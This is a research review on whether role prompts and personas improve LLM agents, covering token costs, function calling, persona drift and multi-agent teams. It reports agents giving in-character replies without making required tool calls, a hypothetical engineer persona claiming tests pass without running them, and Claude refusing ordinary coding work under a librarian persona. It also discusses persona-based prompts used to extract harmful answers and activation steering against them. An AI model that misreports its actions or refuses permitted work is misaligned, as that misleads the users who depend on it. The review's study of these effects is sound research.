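*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested four models on seven sets of questions with five kinds of instruction about answer format, adding filler to keep the prompts roughly equal in length. Much of the difference in accuracy depended on whether a program could read the answer. Unreadable answers probably also inflated some of the gains that Khan and colleagues reported for role prompts. Formatting may affect an agent's success less than it affects accuracy on single questions, because a harness can have the agent retry, though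 retries would use up some of the budget.

### How much the model writes

The amount a model writes is harder to control than the prompt, because the persona partly determines it. Researchers often adjust for it afterwards, as Ji and colleagues did with judged depth. This can mislead if something else, such as a difficult question, affects both the length and the quality of an answer. A more direct test would be to ask the model for equally detailed work without a role, then check that it wrote about as much.

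Agents that write more don't reliably succeed more often. Gloaguen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 mini at four levels of reasoning effort on the bugs that someone had already fixed. It correctly left the code alone on 61.5% of tasks at the lowest level and 65.8% at the highest, which was not a significant change. The best instruction raised this share by 28 points. Context files also made GPT-5.2 write up to 22% more reasoning without significantly improving its success.

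Extra work can even prevent an agent from finishing. In Zhai and colleagues' test, each DeepSeek run had a spending limit of $0.10. The agent reached the limit in 14 of 31 runs with the rules alone, 14 with generic advice and 23 with the specific procedures. The researchers still graded whatever it had saved, but the procedures may have looked less useful than they were because following them cost too much. A demanding profile could also use up the budget, and a larger budget might then change the result with the same role.

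## Does a professional role help an agent that works with tools over many steps?

There is little evidence that a professional role helps, mainly because hardly anyone has tested a role sentence on its own in an agent with tools. In the largest relevant experiment, agents given full profiles solved fewer problems than agents with a plain prompt and ran out of tokens or time more often. In a smaller test of function calling, a longer role description changed the score very little, while strict rules about tool use raised it.

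### Profiles for 503 professions

In *Scientific Agents*, Kassis (2026) evaluated an open-source collection of 503 profiles for professions in science, engineering and medicine. Each profile opens with a role sentence, such as "You are an experienced bioinformatician", then describes how the profession frames problems, which tools it uses, how to troubleshoot and when the work is finished. The median profile has 2,549 words, or about 4,822 tokens. The advice is quite specific. For example, the bioinformatician's checklist includes the organism and the exact version of the reference genome.

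The model was Gemini 3.8 Flash, running in Pi, a harness for coding agents. Kassis compared five system prompts.

| Name | System prompt |
|---|---|
| Baseline | "You are a helpful assistant." |
| Role sentence | The first sentence of the matching profile |
| Generic guide | Long advice on scientific rigour under the same ten headings, with nothing specific to any field |
| Unrelated profile | A full profile of similar length from another domain |
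| Matching profile | The full profile for the question's field |

The unrelated profiles could be very unrelated. For neurology questions, the model was a quantum computing scientist.

The experiment can't show how much of a profile's effect comes from its role, because none of the five prompts gives long instructions without a role. Even the generic guide begins by assigning the model the role of an experienced research scientist.

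### Questions without tools

In the first part of the experiment, the agent answered 4,488 questions without tools. The questions came from nine tests covering subjects such as physics, medicine and laboratory protocols. On average, the agent scored 0.6 percentage points lower with the matching profile than at baseline. The 95% interval ran from −1.5 to +0.2 points, which is the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data.

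Kassis gives the other three prompts' averages across the nine tests only as differences from the matching profile, which scored 0.5 points below the role sentence, 0.9 below the generic guide and 0.3 below the unrelated profile. Subtracting these figures from the profile's own difference gives an estimate for each prompt against the baseline:

- Role sentence: −0.6 − (−0.5) = −0.1
- Generic guide: −0.6 − (−0.9) = +0.3
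- Unrelated profile: −0.6 − (−0.3) = −0.3

The role sentence scored above the baseline on four of the nine tests and below it on five, with differences from −2.0 to +2.2 points. Rounding could shift each estimate by about 0.1. All four longer or shorter alternatives scored within a point of "You are a helpful assistant", and mismatched roles, such as the quantum computing scientist, did about as well as the right experts.

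The prompts differed much more in cost. Matching profiles made the model write 1.5 to 2.3 times as much and raised the cost of a successful call to 2.2 to 4.5 times what it was. The role sentence added little cost, but it lengthened the output on all nine tests, by 3% to 28%.

### Sixty problems with tools

For the second part, Kassis used 60 problems from BioMysteryBench, a test created by Anthropic. For each problem, the agent received a folder of anonymized biological data, such as DNA sequences, and had to analyse the files to answer a question. It had a command line, standard bioinformatics software and internet access, but looking up the original dataset disqualified the run. Each run had to finish within 600,000 tokens and 35 minutes.

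The agent attempted every problem three times with the baseline prompt and three times with the bioinformatician profile.

| | Baseline | Profile |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in run 1 | 60.0% | 48.3% |
| Solved in run 2 | 60.0% | 41.7% |
| Solved in run 3 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Mean | 56.7% | 46.7% |
| Runs that hit the token limit | 44 of 180 | 63 of 180 |
| Runs that hit the time limit | 17 of 180 | 25 of 180 |

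The mean is 10 points lower with the profile than with the baseline, with a 95% interval from −16.7 to −3.3. The baseline succeeded more often on 16 problems and the profile on 5. If the prompt made no difference, a gap this large would turn up less than 1% of the time. This is better evidence of harm than the card game result two sections earlier, where the largest drop could easily have been luck.

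The agent was also less consistent with the profile. Its pass^3, the share of problems it solved in all three runs, was between 30% and 38% with the profile, compared with 40% to 47% with the baseline. These ranges are calculated from the published figures. With the baseline, the agent had 102 successes in total, and 16 problems had mixed outcomes. Each of those contributed one or two successes, so together they contributed between 16 and 32. The rest came from problems solved in all three runs, so there must have been between 24 and 28 of those. With the profile, the total was 84 and 15 problems had mixed outcomes, so the agent solved between 18 and 23 problems every time.

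Kassis didn't test the role sentence on these problems, so the result applies to a long profile and not to "You are an experienced bioinformatician" alone. The generic guide was tested in only one run, where the agent solved 55.0% with it, between the other two prompts' 60.0% and 48.3%. The agent hit a limit 22 times with the guide, 19 times with the baseline and 27 times with the profile. With only 60 attempts per prompt, the guide's score isn't clearly different from either of the others.

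### How a profile uses up the token budget

The harness sent the profile with every call, and the limit counted every token sent, including repeated text that the provider had cached. Over 40 turns, a profile of median length uses

4,822 × 40 = 192,880 tokens

which is 32% of the 600,000 allowed. A role sentence is far too short to cause this problem.

The actual runs were shorter than 40 turns. In run 1, agents with the profile averaged 20.7 turns. Resending a median-length profile over that many turns would use about 100,000 tokens, or 17% of the limit. That is close to the measured increase of about 88,000 tokens, from an average of 258,264 for baseline agents to 346,065 for agents with the profile. The two groups took almost the same number of turns, so resending the profile could account for all of the increase.

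The transcript also goes out again with every call, and it keeps growing. If it grows by g tokens per turn, a run of n turns with a profile of P tokens uses roughly

total = nP + gn²/2

The baseline agents' average of 258,264 tokens over 20.5 turns implies that g is about 1,230. An agent would then reach the limit after about 31 turns without a profile and 28 turns with one, though this estimate is crude because it treats every run as average. Losing even three turns could hurt performance, because they come at the end, when an agent may have finished its analysis and only need to check and report the answer.

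Resending text explains the time-limit stops less well. The profile may have made the model think longer at each step. When the model answered a subset of the questions without tools, the profile raised the median length of its reasoning from about 600 tokens to about 1,300. The difference between 25 stops and 17 could also be chance.

How much this matters depends on how a developer sets the budget. Providers charge less for cached text, so a profile would use up a smaller share of a dollar limit than of a limit that counts all tokens equally.

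### Runs that finished within the limits

Among the run-1 attempts that finished within the limits, the baseline agent solved 36 of 41 (87.8%) and the agent with the profile solved 29 of 33 (87.9%). Over all three runs, the agent with the profile solved a larger share of its finished attempts, 84 of 92 (91%) against 102 of 119 (86%) for the baseline.

Finished runs alone can't show that the profile left the agent's reasoning intact, because the two groups finished different sets of problems. Suppose a test has 40 easy problems and 20 hard ones. One agent runs out of tokens on every hard problem and solves 36 of the easy ones, so it solves 90% of the problems it finishes. Another agent finishes everything and solves the same 36 easy problems plus 15 hard ones, or 85%. The second agent solves more problems but scores lower when we count only finished runs. The profile may likewise have removed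 the hardest problems from its group's average.

The extra stops could still explain the whole gap. With the profile, 27 more runs hit a limit and 18 fewer succeeded. If two-thirds of those 27 had succeeded with more tokens or time, the two prompts would have tied. Running the same problems with a much larger budget would settle this, but Kassis tested only one budget.

There are other reasons for caution. The test covers one model, one harness and one profile. Some runs reused a cloud machine on which only the working folder had been cleared, and no records show which runs shared a machine. Agents installed software in 90 runs, so a later run could have started with tools that an earlier one had spent time installing. The harness also relaunched 19 runs that had hung, although counting them all as failures leaves the gap at 10 points.

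Kassis works for K-Dense, the company that made the profiles. The results are bad for the company's product, so favouritism seems unlikely to explain them. But only the profiles are public, so outsiders can't check the transcripts or the scoring code.

### A 10-point gain that had nothing to do with expertise

Long prompts had one large advantage, which was fewer errors from the provider. On the first attempt at SuperGPQA, the largest question set, many calls failed with such errors, and calls with short prompts failed far more often than calls with long ones.

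| System prompt | Calls that failed | Correct on first attempt, counting failures as wrong | Accuracy after retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 27.9% | 54.0% | 71.4% |
| Role sentence | 14.3% | 63.7% | 71.7% |
| Generic guide | 1.2% | 72.2% | 72.7% |
| Unrelated profile | 0.7% | 71.9% | 72.2% |
| Matching profile | 1.2% | 71.6% | 72.2% |

If each question were run once and errors were scored as wrong answers, a role sentence would appear to add almost 10 points and a profile almost 18. After retries, those gains shrink to 0.3 and 0.8. The unrelated profile helped as much as the matching one, so the cause must be something like prompt length or formatting. Kassis suggests that the provider may handle longer prompts differently under heavy load, but the cause is unknown.

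The effect matters for developers whose software doesn't retry failed calls, but adding retries would be much cheaper than adding 5,000 tokens to every prompt. The effect hardly mattered in the tool-using test, where only one of 420 runs ended in a provider error.

### Role prompts and function calls

*Talk Less, Call Right* (Ruangtanusak, Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul, 2025) compared role prompts for an agent that has to stay in character in a fantasy game, for example as a shopkeeper, while calling functions to look up items, complete sales or register a player for a quest. The model was GPT-4o mini, which is now very old. A competition's scoring system graded each prompt on a tool-using task and a conversation task.

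| Prompt | Tool-using task | Conversation task | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.442 | 0.597 | 0.519 |
| Basic role prompt | 0.451 | 0.595 | 0.523 |
| Role prompt with added advice on tools | 0.448 | 0.617 | 0.533 |
| Prompt optimized by software | 0.464 | 0.613 | 0.538 |
| Role prompt with strict tool rules | 0.531 | 0.611 | 0.571 |

The basic role prompt added 0.004 to the overall score, which is probably noise, since there is only one score per prompt. But the baseline prompt already gave the model a role, as a "Function Call Planner" when choosing functions and an immersive game character when speaking. The basic role prompt left the function-calling instructions unchanged and expanded only the character's description and setting. So the comparison shows that a longer persona made little difference, but it doesn't test whether having a persona helps.

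The strict rules added much more. They required the agent to call a function before saying anything, make at most one call per turn and use the exact parameter names. Ruangtanusak and colleagues wrote them after looking at where earlier prompts failed. In 13 turns they examined, the agent missed six tool calls, and in five of those cases it replied in character instead. For instance, when a player asked to join a quest, the agent answered "Great! You are accepted." without calling the function that looks up the quest.

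This suggests that a persona can hurt a tool-using agent when the prompt mostly emphasizes staying in character, because the agent can give a convincing reply instead of taking the action. A "senior software engineer" that says the tests pass without running them would be making the same mistake, although a professional role probably creates less pressure to keep talking than a shopkeeper role does.

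The rules had drawbacks too. When a player asked about a bow and its strength, the agent with the earlier prompt made two calls and correctly gave the bow's attack value as 8. With the one-call rule, the agent made a single call and described the attack power as "well-suited for quick hunts", leaving out the number. Even with the best prompt, the agent chose exactly the right functions only 31% of the time on the researchers' own validation set.

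### Roles for software engineering

*mimeo* (Kassis, 2026), by the same author as *Scientific Agents*, did give a coding agent a one-line persona. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 5, and the personas were based on four real experts, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The study compared no persona, a one-line persona, a profile that a model wrote from memory and a profile compiled from the expert's published work. On four engineering tasks with planted problems, the agent found 94% to 97% of the problems with every prompt. It found at least 95% with no persona, so the test had almost no room to show an improvement.

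The one-line persona did cause some errors on a different test, in which the agent answered 20 questions about obscure positions the experts had taken. Without a persona, the agent never attributed a wrong position to the expert. It did so in one to three answers with the one-line persona, depending on the grader, and in three or four with the profile written from memory. The numbers are small, but all four graders found the same pattern. A persona seems to make the model more willing to answer as the expert when it doesn't know what the expert thinks.

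*The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (Salomon, Israel and colleagues, 2026) used longer fictional biographies of a thorough engineer, an engineer who keeps things minimal, and a research librarian. With each persona, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each did 12 coding tasks five times, giving a single answer each time without tools. None of the personas raised the share of tests passed.

| Persona | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
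|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 97% |
| Thorough engineer | 87% | 96% |
| Minimalist engineer | 90% | 96% |
| Research librarian | 67% | 95% |

When given the librarian biography, Claude began most answers by saying it wasn't a programmer, and 12 of its 60 answers contained no code. In one, it offered to find the user three books on data structures instead. The biography didn't mention refusing to code, and GPT-5.5 wrote the code when given the same biography. The effect on Claude was much larger than the effect of unrelated scientific profiles on Gemini, possibly because those profiles still describe technical experts.

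The minimalist engineer persona cut the length of Claude's answers by 30% and made the structure of its code more similar between runs, but lowered correctness by about two points. In an agent, shorter answers would leave more of the budget for later steps. However, the persona's biography mentions that the engineer's code tends to be short, so a plain request for short code might work just as well.

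Personas may help more with written procedures. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* tested models that wrote plans and documents in conversations of three to five turns. A persona raised a judge's ratings of completeness and usability by 10% of the scale for GPT-5.4 but lowered them by 5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models had no tools, so it is unknown whether the higher-rated procedures would have worked better.

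### The missing tests on standard agent benchmarks

No published experiment appears to remove or swap only the role sentence on any of the standard agent benchmarks. These include SWE-bench (fixing real software bugs), Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks), τ-bench (customer service under a rulebook) and tests of secure coding. Cao and colleagues gave agents professions such as farmer and developer, but their tests were too small to detect modest effects.

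This is surprising, because role sentences are common in these tools. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents and quotes many of their opening lines. Aider tells the model to "Act as an expert software developer". Pi's coding layer calls the model an expert coding assistant. Mini-SWE-agent has only "You are a helpful assistant that can interact with a computer", and the latest versions of OpenAI's Codex just name the agent and its model. It would be easy to delete or replace one of these lines and rerun a benchmark.

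Several recent studies come close but change something else:

- Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SHarP*, removed parts of agent harnesses to see which ones mattered. OpenHands, a general-purpose agent, solved 29.4% of a set of research questions with all 27 removable parts and 35.0% with only three. With none, it solved 14.4%. A part is a whole tool, mechanism or block of instructions, so these totals can't isolate a role sentence, but they show how much of a prompt can be dead weight.
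- In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), five Claude Code agents lived in a simulated world for 30 hours without their persona file and with a much shorter system prompt. They took up about the same range of activities as agents with the full setup. The researchers weren't measuring success at a task.
- Two studies of secure coding varied the instructions. *RealSec-bench* (2026) added secure-coding guidelines to a prompt that already made the model an expert Java programmer, and *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) added a reminder to follow good security practice.
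- In *PersonaCodeBench* (2026), removing the persona raised GPT-6 Luna's success from 19% to 45%. But the persona belonged to the simulated user, and removing it also removed extra requirements that the agent had to meet.

Studies of instructions in agents are better designed. In *HarnessMinusMinus* (2026), removing guidance written for the type of task, or replacing it with guidance for another type, lowered success from 66% to about 49%. The result was nearly the same across three random seeds. Researchers could test a role sentence the same way.

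Poor controls are an old problem in this field. In 2024, Luz de Araujo and colleagues searched for papers on personas and role-play and found 170. Only nine used personas to improve performance on a task, and some of those nine had no comparison without a persona.

### Longer tasks

The agents in these tests did much shorter work than many agents do now.

| Test | Typical or maximum length |
|---|---|
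| Ruangtanusak and colleagues, game characters | One reply, usually with one tool call |
| Kassis, bioinformatics | About 21 turns, at most 35 minutes |
| *HarnessMinusMinus* | About 34 calls |

By comparison, a software agent in *SWE-MILE* (2026) averaged around 80 turns on SWE-bench tasks, and *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) allowed agents 100 steps for tasks on a desktop computer. The agents in the simulated world ran for 30 hours, about 50 times the limit in the bioinformatics test.

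The bioinformatics result doesn't scale up in a simple way. At 80 turns, a median profile would use about 386,000 tokens, or 64% of the limit in that test. But nobody would give an 80-turn task such a small budget, and the profile's share of the total falls as the transcript grows. From the formula above, that share is

P / (P + gn/2)

With the same values as before, the profile makes up about 27% of all tokens in a 21-turn run and 9% in an 80-turn run. So if developers raise budgets to match what longer tasks need, a profile should cause fewer long runs than short ones to hit the limit. Harnesses that shorten old parts of the transcript would weaken this effect, because the profile stays the same length while the rest of the transcript shrinks.

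A developer could also avoid this drawback by letting the agent load only the relevant part of a profile when it needs it, which Kassis recommends testing. But agents may not open the profiles. When the expert profiles in *mimeo* were available on demand, the agent opened them in only 5 of 16 runs.

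## Does a persona last through a long session?

A persona tends to fade during a long session, even though the model receives the persona prompt again with every call. Researchers call this persona drift. In the longest test, fictional characters faded fastest when users asked for practical help, the kind of conversation closest to an agent's work. Losing the persona didn't clearly make the models worse at following instructions, and on some measures they improved. An agent that has lost its persona may therefore be just as reliable as before.

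### A hundred rounds in character

*Persistent Personas?* tested seven models, from a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters to Gemini 2.5 Flash, all now superseded. Each model played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, the office manager Michael Scott and the spaceship computer HAL 9000. The persona prompt contained a one-paragraph description of the character and instructions to stay in character and not reveal that the model was an AI. The baseline had no persona.

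The researchers ran two kinds of dialogue, each with 102 user messages. In persona-directed dialogues, the user interviewed the character with questions such as "What is your favorite book or author?" In goal-oriented dialogues, the user's messages came from a collection of real conversations with language models and included requests for help with a shortbread recipe and a four-day trip to Lyon.

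To find out how a long dialogue affects later answers, the researchers used a method they call dialogue conditioning:

1. They generated a complete dialogue for one model and one character, and stored it.
2. They cut it at ten evenly spaced points, which for 102 rounds means after 0, 11, 22, 34, 45, 56, 68, 79, 90 and 102 rounds.
3. They put the dialogue up to one of these points before a test question, with the persona prompt still at the top, and had the model answer.
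4. They did the same for every other question in the test, starting from the stored dialogue each time, so that no test question could influence another.
5. They compared the scores at the ten points.

The test questions are the same at every point, so a consistent change in the score must come from the dialogue before them. Reusing a stored dialogue also requires far fewer responses. Asking all 294 questions in IFBench, the test of precise constraints mentioned earlier, after 102 rounds takes about 400 responses this way, compared with about 30,000 if each question gets a new dialogue.

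A judge model rated the replies within the dialogues from 1 to 5 for style, knowledge of the character's background and staying in character. In goal-oriented dialogues, the ratings were significantly lower by round 7 and never recovered. In interviews, they were significantly lower only in the final rounds. The published charts suggest that the gap between the two kinds of dialogue grew to between one and two points.

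Answers to questions about the characters also got worse. With no earlier dialogue, the judge preferred the model's answer to a reference answer roughly 95% of the time. After long dialogues, this fell to roughly 80%.

As the characters faded, the models behaved more like the baseline. The researchers used software to find word patterns that distinguished a character's answers from the baseline's, such as "Gaston" with "fights" for the character and "As an AI" for the baseline. After the full dialogues, the software found 41% fewer of these patterns. Every dialogue fit within the model's context window, filling at most about three-quarters of it.

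### Following instructions as the persona fades

At the start, the models followed general instructions less well with a persona than without one, by up to about 10 percentage points. In interviews, the models with a persona gradually caught up. In goal-oriented dialogues, their answers got better at first and then worse, and the answers of models without a persona also got worse in later rounds.

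These results are weak evidence because they depend on a judge that was unreliable for this task. When one of the researchers compared 50 pairs of answers, they agreed with the judge on 58% of them, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

IFBench is more trustworthy because a program scores it. Average accuracy stayed between about 23% and 27% throughout. Where models with a persona scored below the baseline, the gap was a few percentage points, much smaller than in the IFEval tests. IFBench is harder, so the models had less accuracy to lose.

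Accuracy on IFBench declined steadily in goal-oriented dialogues, both with and without a persona. The gap between the two narrowed in long dialogues because the baseline without a persona got worse. This suggests that conversation length caused much of the decline. A developer who watched only an agent with a persona might see it break more rules after 100 rounds and wrongly blame a weakening persona.

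The clearest improvement was in safety. Models with a persona refused roughly 60% of harmful requests at the start and up to about 90% later. When playing Lestat, the larger Gemma model at first answered a question about how to kill someone painfully, but refused after 102 rounds. In interviews, the models also refused harmless requests more often. When playing the witch Mary Sibley, the same model would no longer explain how to stage a massacre for a television show.

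Larger models stayed in character better, and having a persona hurt their instruction following less. But Gemini 2.5 Flash still did significantly worse with a persona than without one.

### Why personas fade

One possible cause of drift is that the growing transcript weakens the system prompt's influence. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a model talk to each other, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French." At each round, they replaced one copy's message with a test question and used a short program to score the other's answer. LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5, both now very old, drifted significantly from their system prompts within eight rounds. The LLaMA model also began to follow the other copy's instructions.

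Li and colleagues suspected the attention mechanism. When a model produces a token, it gives every earlier token a weight, and in each part of the mechanism these weights add up to 1. The system prompt's share is the sum of the weights on its tokens:

share = α₁ + α₂ + … + αₛ

where s is the number of tokens in the system prompt. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 250-token persona prompt would get 2.5% of it in a transcript of 10,000 tokens and 0.25% in one of 100,000.

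In a smaller LLaMA model, the system prompt's share of attention stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply at the next turn. Li and colleagues explain this mathematically for a simplified model. The model's own text stays within a narrow range of internal representations, and text from outside widens that range. If this is right, an agent's system prompt might lose influence mainly when tool results arrive, since they also come from outside. The measurement covered one part of the attention mechanism in 12 conversations. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, it shows only that attention and obedience declined together.

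Length can't be the whole cause, because *Persistent Personas?* compared dialogues with equal numbers of tokens and the two kinds still gave different results.

Another possible cause is that the model tends to return to the character it learned in training. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an account in which a model's character converges on whatever its training reinforced most. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this default character inside three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters.

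They had each model play 275 roles and answer the same 240 questions in each one. They recorded the model's internal activations and averaged them for each role. They did the same for the model's ordinary behaviour as an assistant. The assistant axis is the difference:

assistant axis = average activations as the default assistant − average activations across the roles

Projecting a reply's activations onto this axis gives a single number for how closely the model resembles its default character. Consultант, reviewer, analyst and engineer roles were close to the default, while ghosts and bards were at the far end. Anthropic, where three of the five researchers work, associates the axis with "helpful, professional human archetypes".

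A reply's position depended mostly on the user's latest message, which predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in position but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Technical questions, requests for edits and well-defined tasks kept the models near the default.

In one conversation, Lu and colleagues told a Qwen model to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, which moved it far from its default. The user then asked ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and the model's position gradually returned to its normal range. When then asked about getting a fake passport, it refused half the time, although it had consistently answered earlier unethical questions. This is only one example, but it may explain why characters fade faster in goal-oriented dialogues, where each practical question could pull the model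 back towards its default.

The two causes could work together, and there may be others. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) suggests that sycophancy contributes, because training rewards models for responses that seem expected and socially desirable.

Lu and colleagues mainly use "persona drift" for the opposite change, when a model with no assigned role moves away from its default. This happened in conversations about the model's own nature and with emotionally vulnerable users. In coding conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed within their normal range. This kind of drift is therefore probably a small risk for a coding agent with only a bare identity statement, at least in short sessions.

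### From vampires to software engineers

Fading is easy to see when the persona is a fictional character. For example, a model playing a vampire has clearly dropped the role if it gives a shortbread recipe in plain numbered steps. But a senior software engineer writes much like the default assistant, so if that role faded, a judge might not notice and the agent's behaviour might hardly change.

A model may adopt a professional role only superficially, even at the start of a session. When Lu and colleagues told a Qwen model that it was a debugger and asked for its name, it answered that it was Qwen, a large language model. It claimed to be Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years of experience, only after they shifted its activations away from the default.

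Using fictional characters probably also exaggerated the conflict between keeping a persona and following instructions, because the prompts required the model to stay in character while most of the users' requests had nothing to do with the character. A model given the role of software engineer has no such conflict when it fixes a bug.

Drift could do more harm when the prompt is a profile, because a profile contains working methods as well as a role. If an agent stops reproducing bugs before it edits the code, that matters even if it still sounds like an engineer. Li and colleagues tested five categories of system prompt, four of which concerned things like answer formats, languages and facts to remember, and adherence to the prompts fell on average. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites later work in which models of several designs followed instructions less well as conversations got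 longer.

Answering a question after a stored dialogue also differs from doing one long task. An early mistake in an agent's run can affect later steps, whereas in the goal-oriented dialogues a poor shortbread recipe had no effect on whether the next answer about Lyon was correct. Dialogue conditioning measures how a long transcript affects one new answer, so it can't measure whether an agent recovers from a mistake or finishes within its budget.

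The dialogues also had a new user message in every round, while a coding agent may receive one request followed by dozens of tool results. Lu and colleagues found that the latest user message largely determines a model's position, but they didn't test what happens when the user says nothing for 80 turns.

### Repeating the role

The simplest remedy is to repeat the role later in the session. Li and colleagues tried repeating the system prompt before each user message, and compared this with another existing method and their own, split-softmax, which directly increases the model's attention to the system prompt. Split-softmax gave the best trade-off between following the system prompt and general performance. For agents, this trade-off means that making the model follow its persona more closely may make the rest of its work worse.

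*ContextEcho* (2026) tested a reminder in long coding sessions, which are much closer to an agent's work. The researchers inserted an exchange of about 78 tokens once, just before the next task. The exchange reminded the model that it was an AI assistant and showed one example of the required output format.

The reminder raised compliance by 8.1 percentage points on four strict format rules, which were of a different kind from the one in the example. But a placebo exchange with the same structure and no persona worked at least as well, so reminding the model of its identity seems to have contributed nothing to the improvement. The persona was the model's default identity, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit from repeating a professional role.

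Frequent reminders don't always keep a model in character either. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues reminded models of their role at every step and generated a new reply whenever a model stopped playing it, but the models still often contradicted their personas.

### Training a model to stay in character

Abdulhai and colleagues then trained the models to be more consistent. The models simulated users: a chat partner, a student and a patient seeking mental health support. Such personas can conflict with a model's training to be cheerful and helpful. For instance, a model playing a depressed patient may seem cured after one exchange.

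The researchers used a judge model to measure three kinds of consistency:

- **Prompt-to-line consistency** is the share of the model's lines that fit its persona prompt.
- **Line-to-line consistency** is the share that contradict nothing the model has already said. A single contradiction with any earlier line counts as a failure.
- **Q&A consistency** tests whether answers inferred from the conversation match answers taken from the persona prompt, such as whether the patient likes crowds.

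They used these scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make highly rated lines more likely. Training reduced inconsistency by more than 55%, so if 20 of every 100 lines had contradicted the persona before, fewer than 9 would afterwards.

Some of that gain may come from the model learning what the judge scores highly, because a judge supplied both the rewards and the final scores, though Abdulhai and colleagues did check their measures against human ratings. The larger problem for agents is that the training rewarded only consistency. That suits a simulated patient, whose job is to stay convincing, but a coding agent may stay convincing as an engineer and still fail its tests. Like PRISM, the method also requires access to a model's weights.

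### Does restoring the persona restore task success?

None of these experiments restored a professional role late in an agent's run and measured whether the agent then completed more tasks. The evidence gives little reason to expect that it would. Models with fictional personas started out worse than the baseline at following instructions, so restoring those personas might make them worse again. In *ContextEcho*, the placebo did as well as the reminder.

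Lu and colleagues tested something similar by holding two models close to their default character. They set a minimum position on the assistant axis and corrected the activations whenever a model fell below it:

h ← h − v × min(position − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activations, v is the assistant axis and τ is the minimum. If the position is 2 and the minimum is 5, the bracket gives −3, so the correction moves the model 3 units towards its default. If the position is above 5, nothing changes.

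Making the persona more stable in this way reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that used a persona to obtain harmful answers. Scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence stayed about the same, though some settings raised a few slightly. These tests used single questions with no long session beforehand, so the models may not have lost any ability that a more stable persona could restore.

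### Keeping track of the task instead

An agent on a long task also has to keep track of which steps it has finished, which it can't start yet and which the user has cancelled. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested ways of giving an agent this information. A simulated user guided it through a procurement project, asking for steps out of order, changing the plan and sometimes mentioning finished work again. The agent had to carry out each permitted step exactly once unless the user told it to repeat one.

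The table gives the results for Qwen3-235B without reasoning at each turn.

| How the agent learned the state of the task | Strict success rate |
|---|---|
| From the transcript alone | 38% |
| From an accurate checklist, shown every turn | 55% |
| From a one-line directive each turn, such as "already done" | 84% |
| From the same directive, with software that also blocks wrong actions | 98% |

Every version of the instructions began "You are my project agent", so a change of role can't explain why the agent's success rate varied by 60 percentage points.

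Showing the agent the right information was often not enough. In one project, the agent had already obtained an insurance certificate when the user mentioned the insurance again, without asking for a new certificate. The agent noted that the checklist marked the step as done, but repeated it anyway. A status list that the agent kept itself worked better than the accurate checklist, even though nothing verified the agent's entries.

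The 98% figure reflects the software more than the agent. A simple program that carried out every request and remembered nothing would score 99% with the same software, because it blocks nearly every mistake the program could make. When agents reasoned at each turn, the four methods differed less and the top two no longer differed significantly, so agents that reason before acting would probably gain less than the table shows.

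The benefit also depended on the kind of mistake an agent made. Blocking actions that broke the airline's policy raised the same model's mean success from 39% to 54% on the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a customer-service test, but made no difference to a 35-billion-parameter model that rarely broke the policy. PM-Bench requires an agent to recognize from ordinary text when it is time to act. The software sometimes got this wrong, and enforcing its output made the smaller model do worse than it did with the transcript alone.

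## Do assigned roles help a team of agents?

Some developers divide a task among several agents and give each one its own role prompt. These prompts do get the agents to divide the work, but in the most direct test, teams with roles gave no better first answers than teams without roles and corrected fewer of their mistakes. One team with roles fixed far more software bugs than a single agent did, but the team also had extra model calls and test results.

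### Dividing the work and the decisions

In a common arrangement, a planner breaks the task into steps, an executor carries them out and a reviewer checks the result. The same model often plays all three roles. In the earlier bug-fixing example, the planner might choose which files to inspect, the executor would edit them, and the reviewer would approve the change or send it back.

These role prompts assign decisions as well as work. The most important decision is when to submit an answer. If the tests run only after the reviewer approves a change, the reviewer also controls how often the team discovers its mistakes.

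### Deleting the roles but keeping the team

In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) deleted the role instructions from a team of three agents. They kept the agents, their order, the limit on calls and the outside evaluator the same. All three agents in a team used the same model, either gemma-4-31B, gpt-oss-120b or Llama-3.3-70B. The teams attempted competition maths problems from the Omni-MATH benchmark, 1,600 for the first two models and 400 for Llama. Teams using the first two models also attempted 574 college science questions from SciBench.

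Each run worked as follows:

1. The three agents each wrote a message in turn. This made one cycle, and a run had at most six.
2. If the third agent approved, the team's latest answer went to the evaluator, a model that had the correct answer.
3. A correct answer ended the run. After a wrong one, the evaluator returned a hint, which it had instructions to write without giving the answer away.
4. If the third agent didn't approve, the team began another cycle with no new feedback.
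5. If a team never submitted anything, the evaluator graded its final answer once at the end.

In the team with roles, the planner had to plan without calculating or stating an answer. The reviewer could approve only a complete answer in the right form, and had to send the work back after a wrong submission. In the team without roles, every agent received the same prompt: "You are one of three agents collaboratively solving this problem. Continue the work." The prompt also required each agent to give its current best answer and say whether the team was ready to submit.

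The table gives the results for gemma-4 on Omni-MATH. First-pass accuracy is the share of runs in which the first graded answer was correct, and recovery is the share of the other runs that still ended with a correct answer.

| | With roles | Without roles |
|---|---|---|
| First cycles in which all three agents gave a final answer | 0% | 97% |
| First-pass accuracy | About 80% | About 80% |
| Recovery | 22.2% | 60.9% |
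| Final accuracy | 84.6% | 92.1% |

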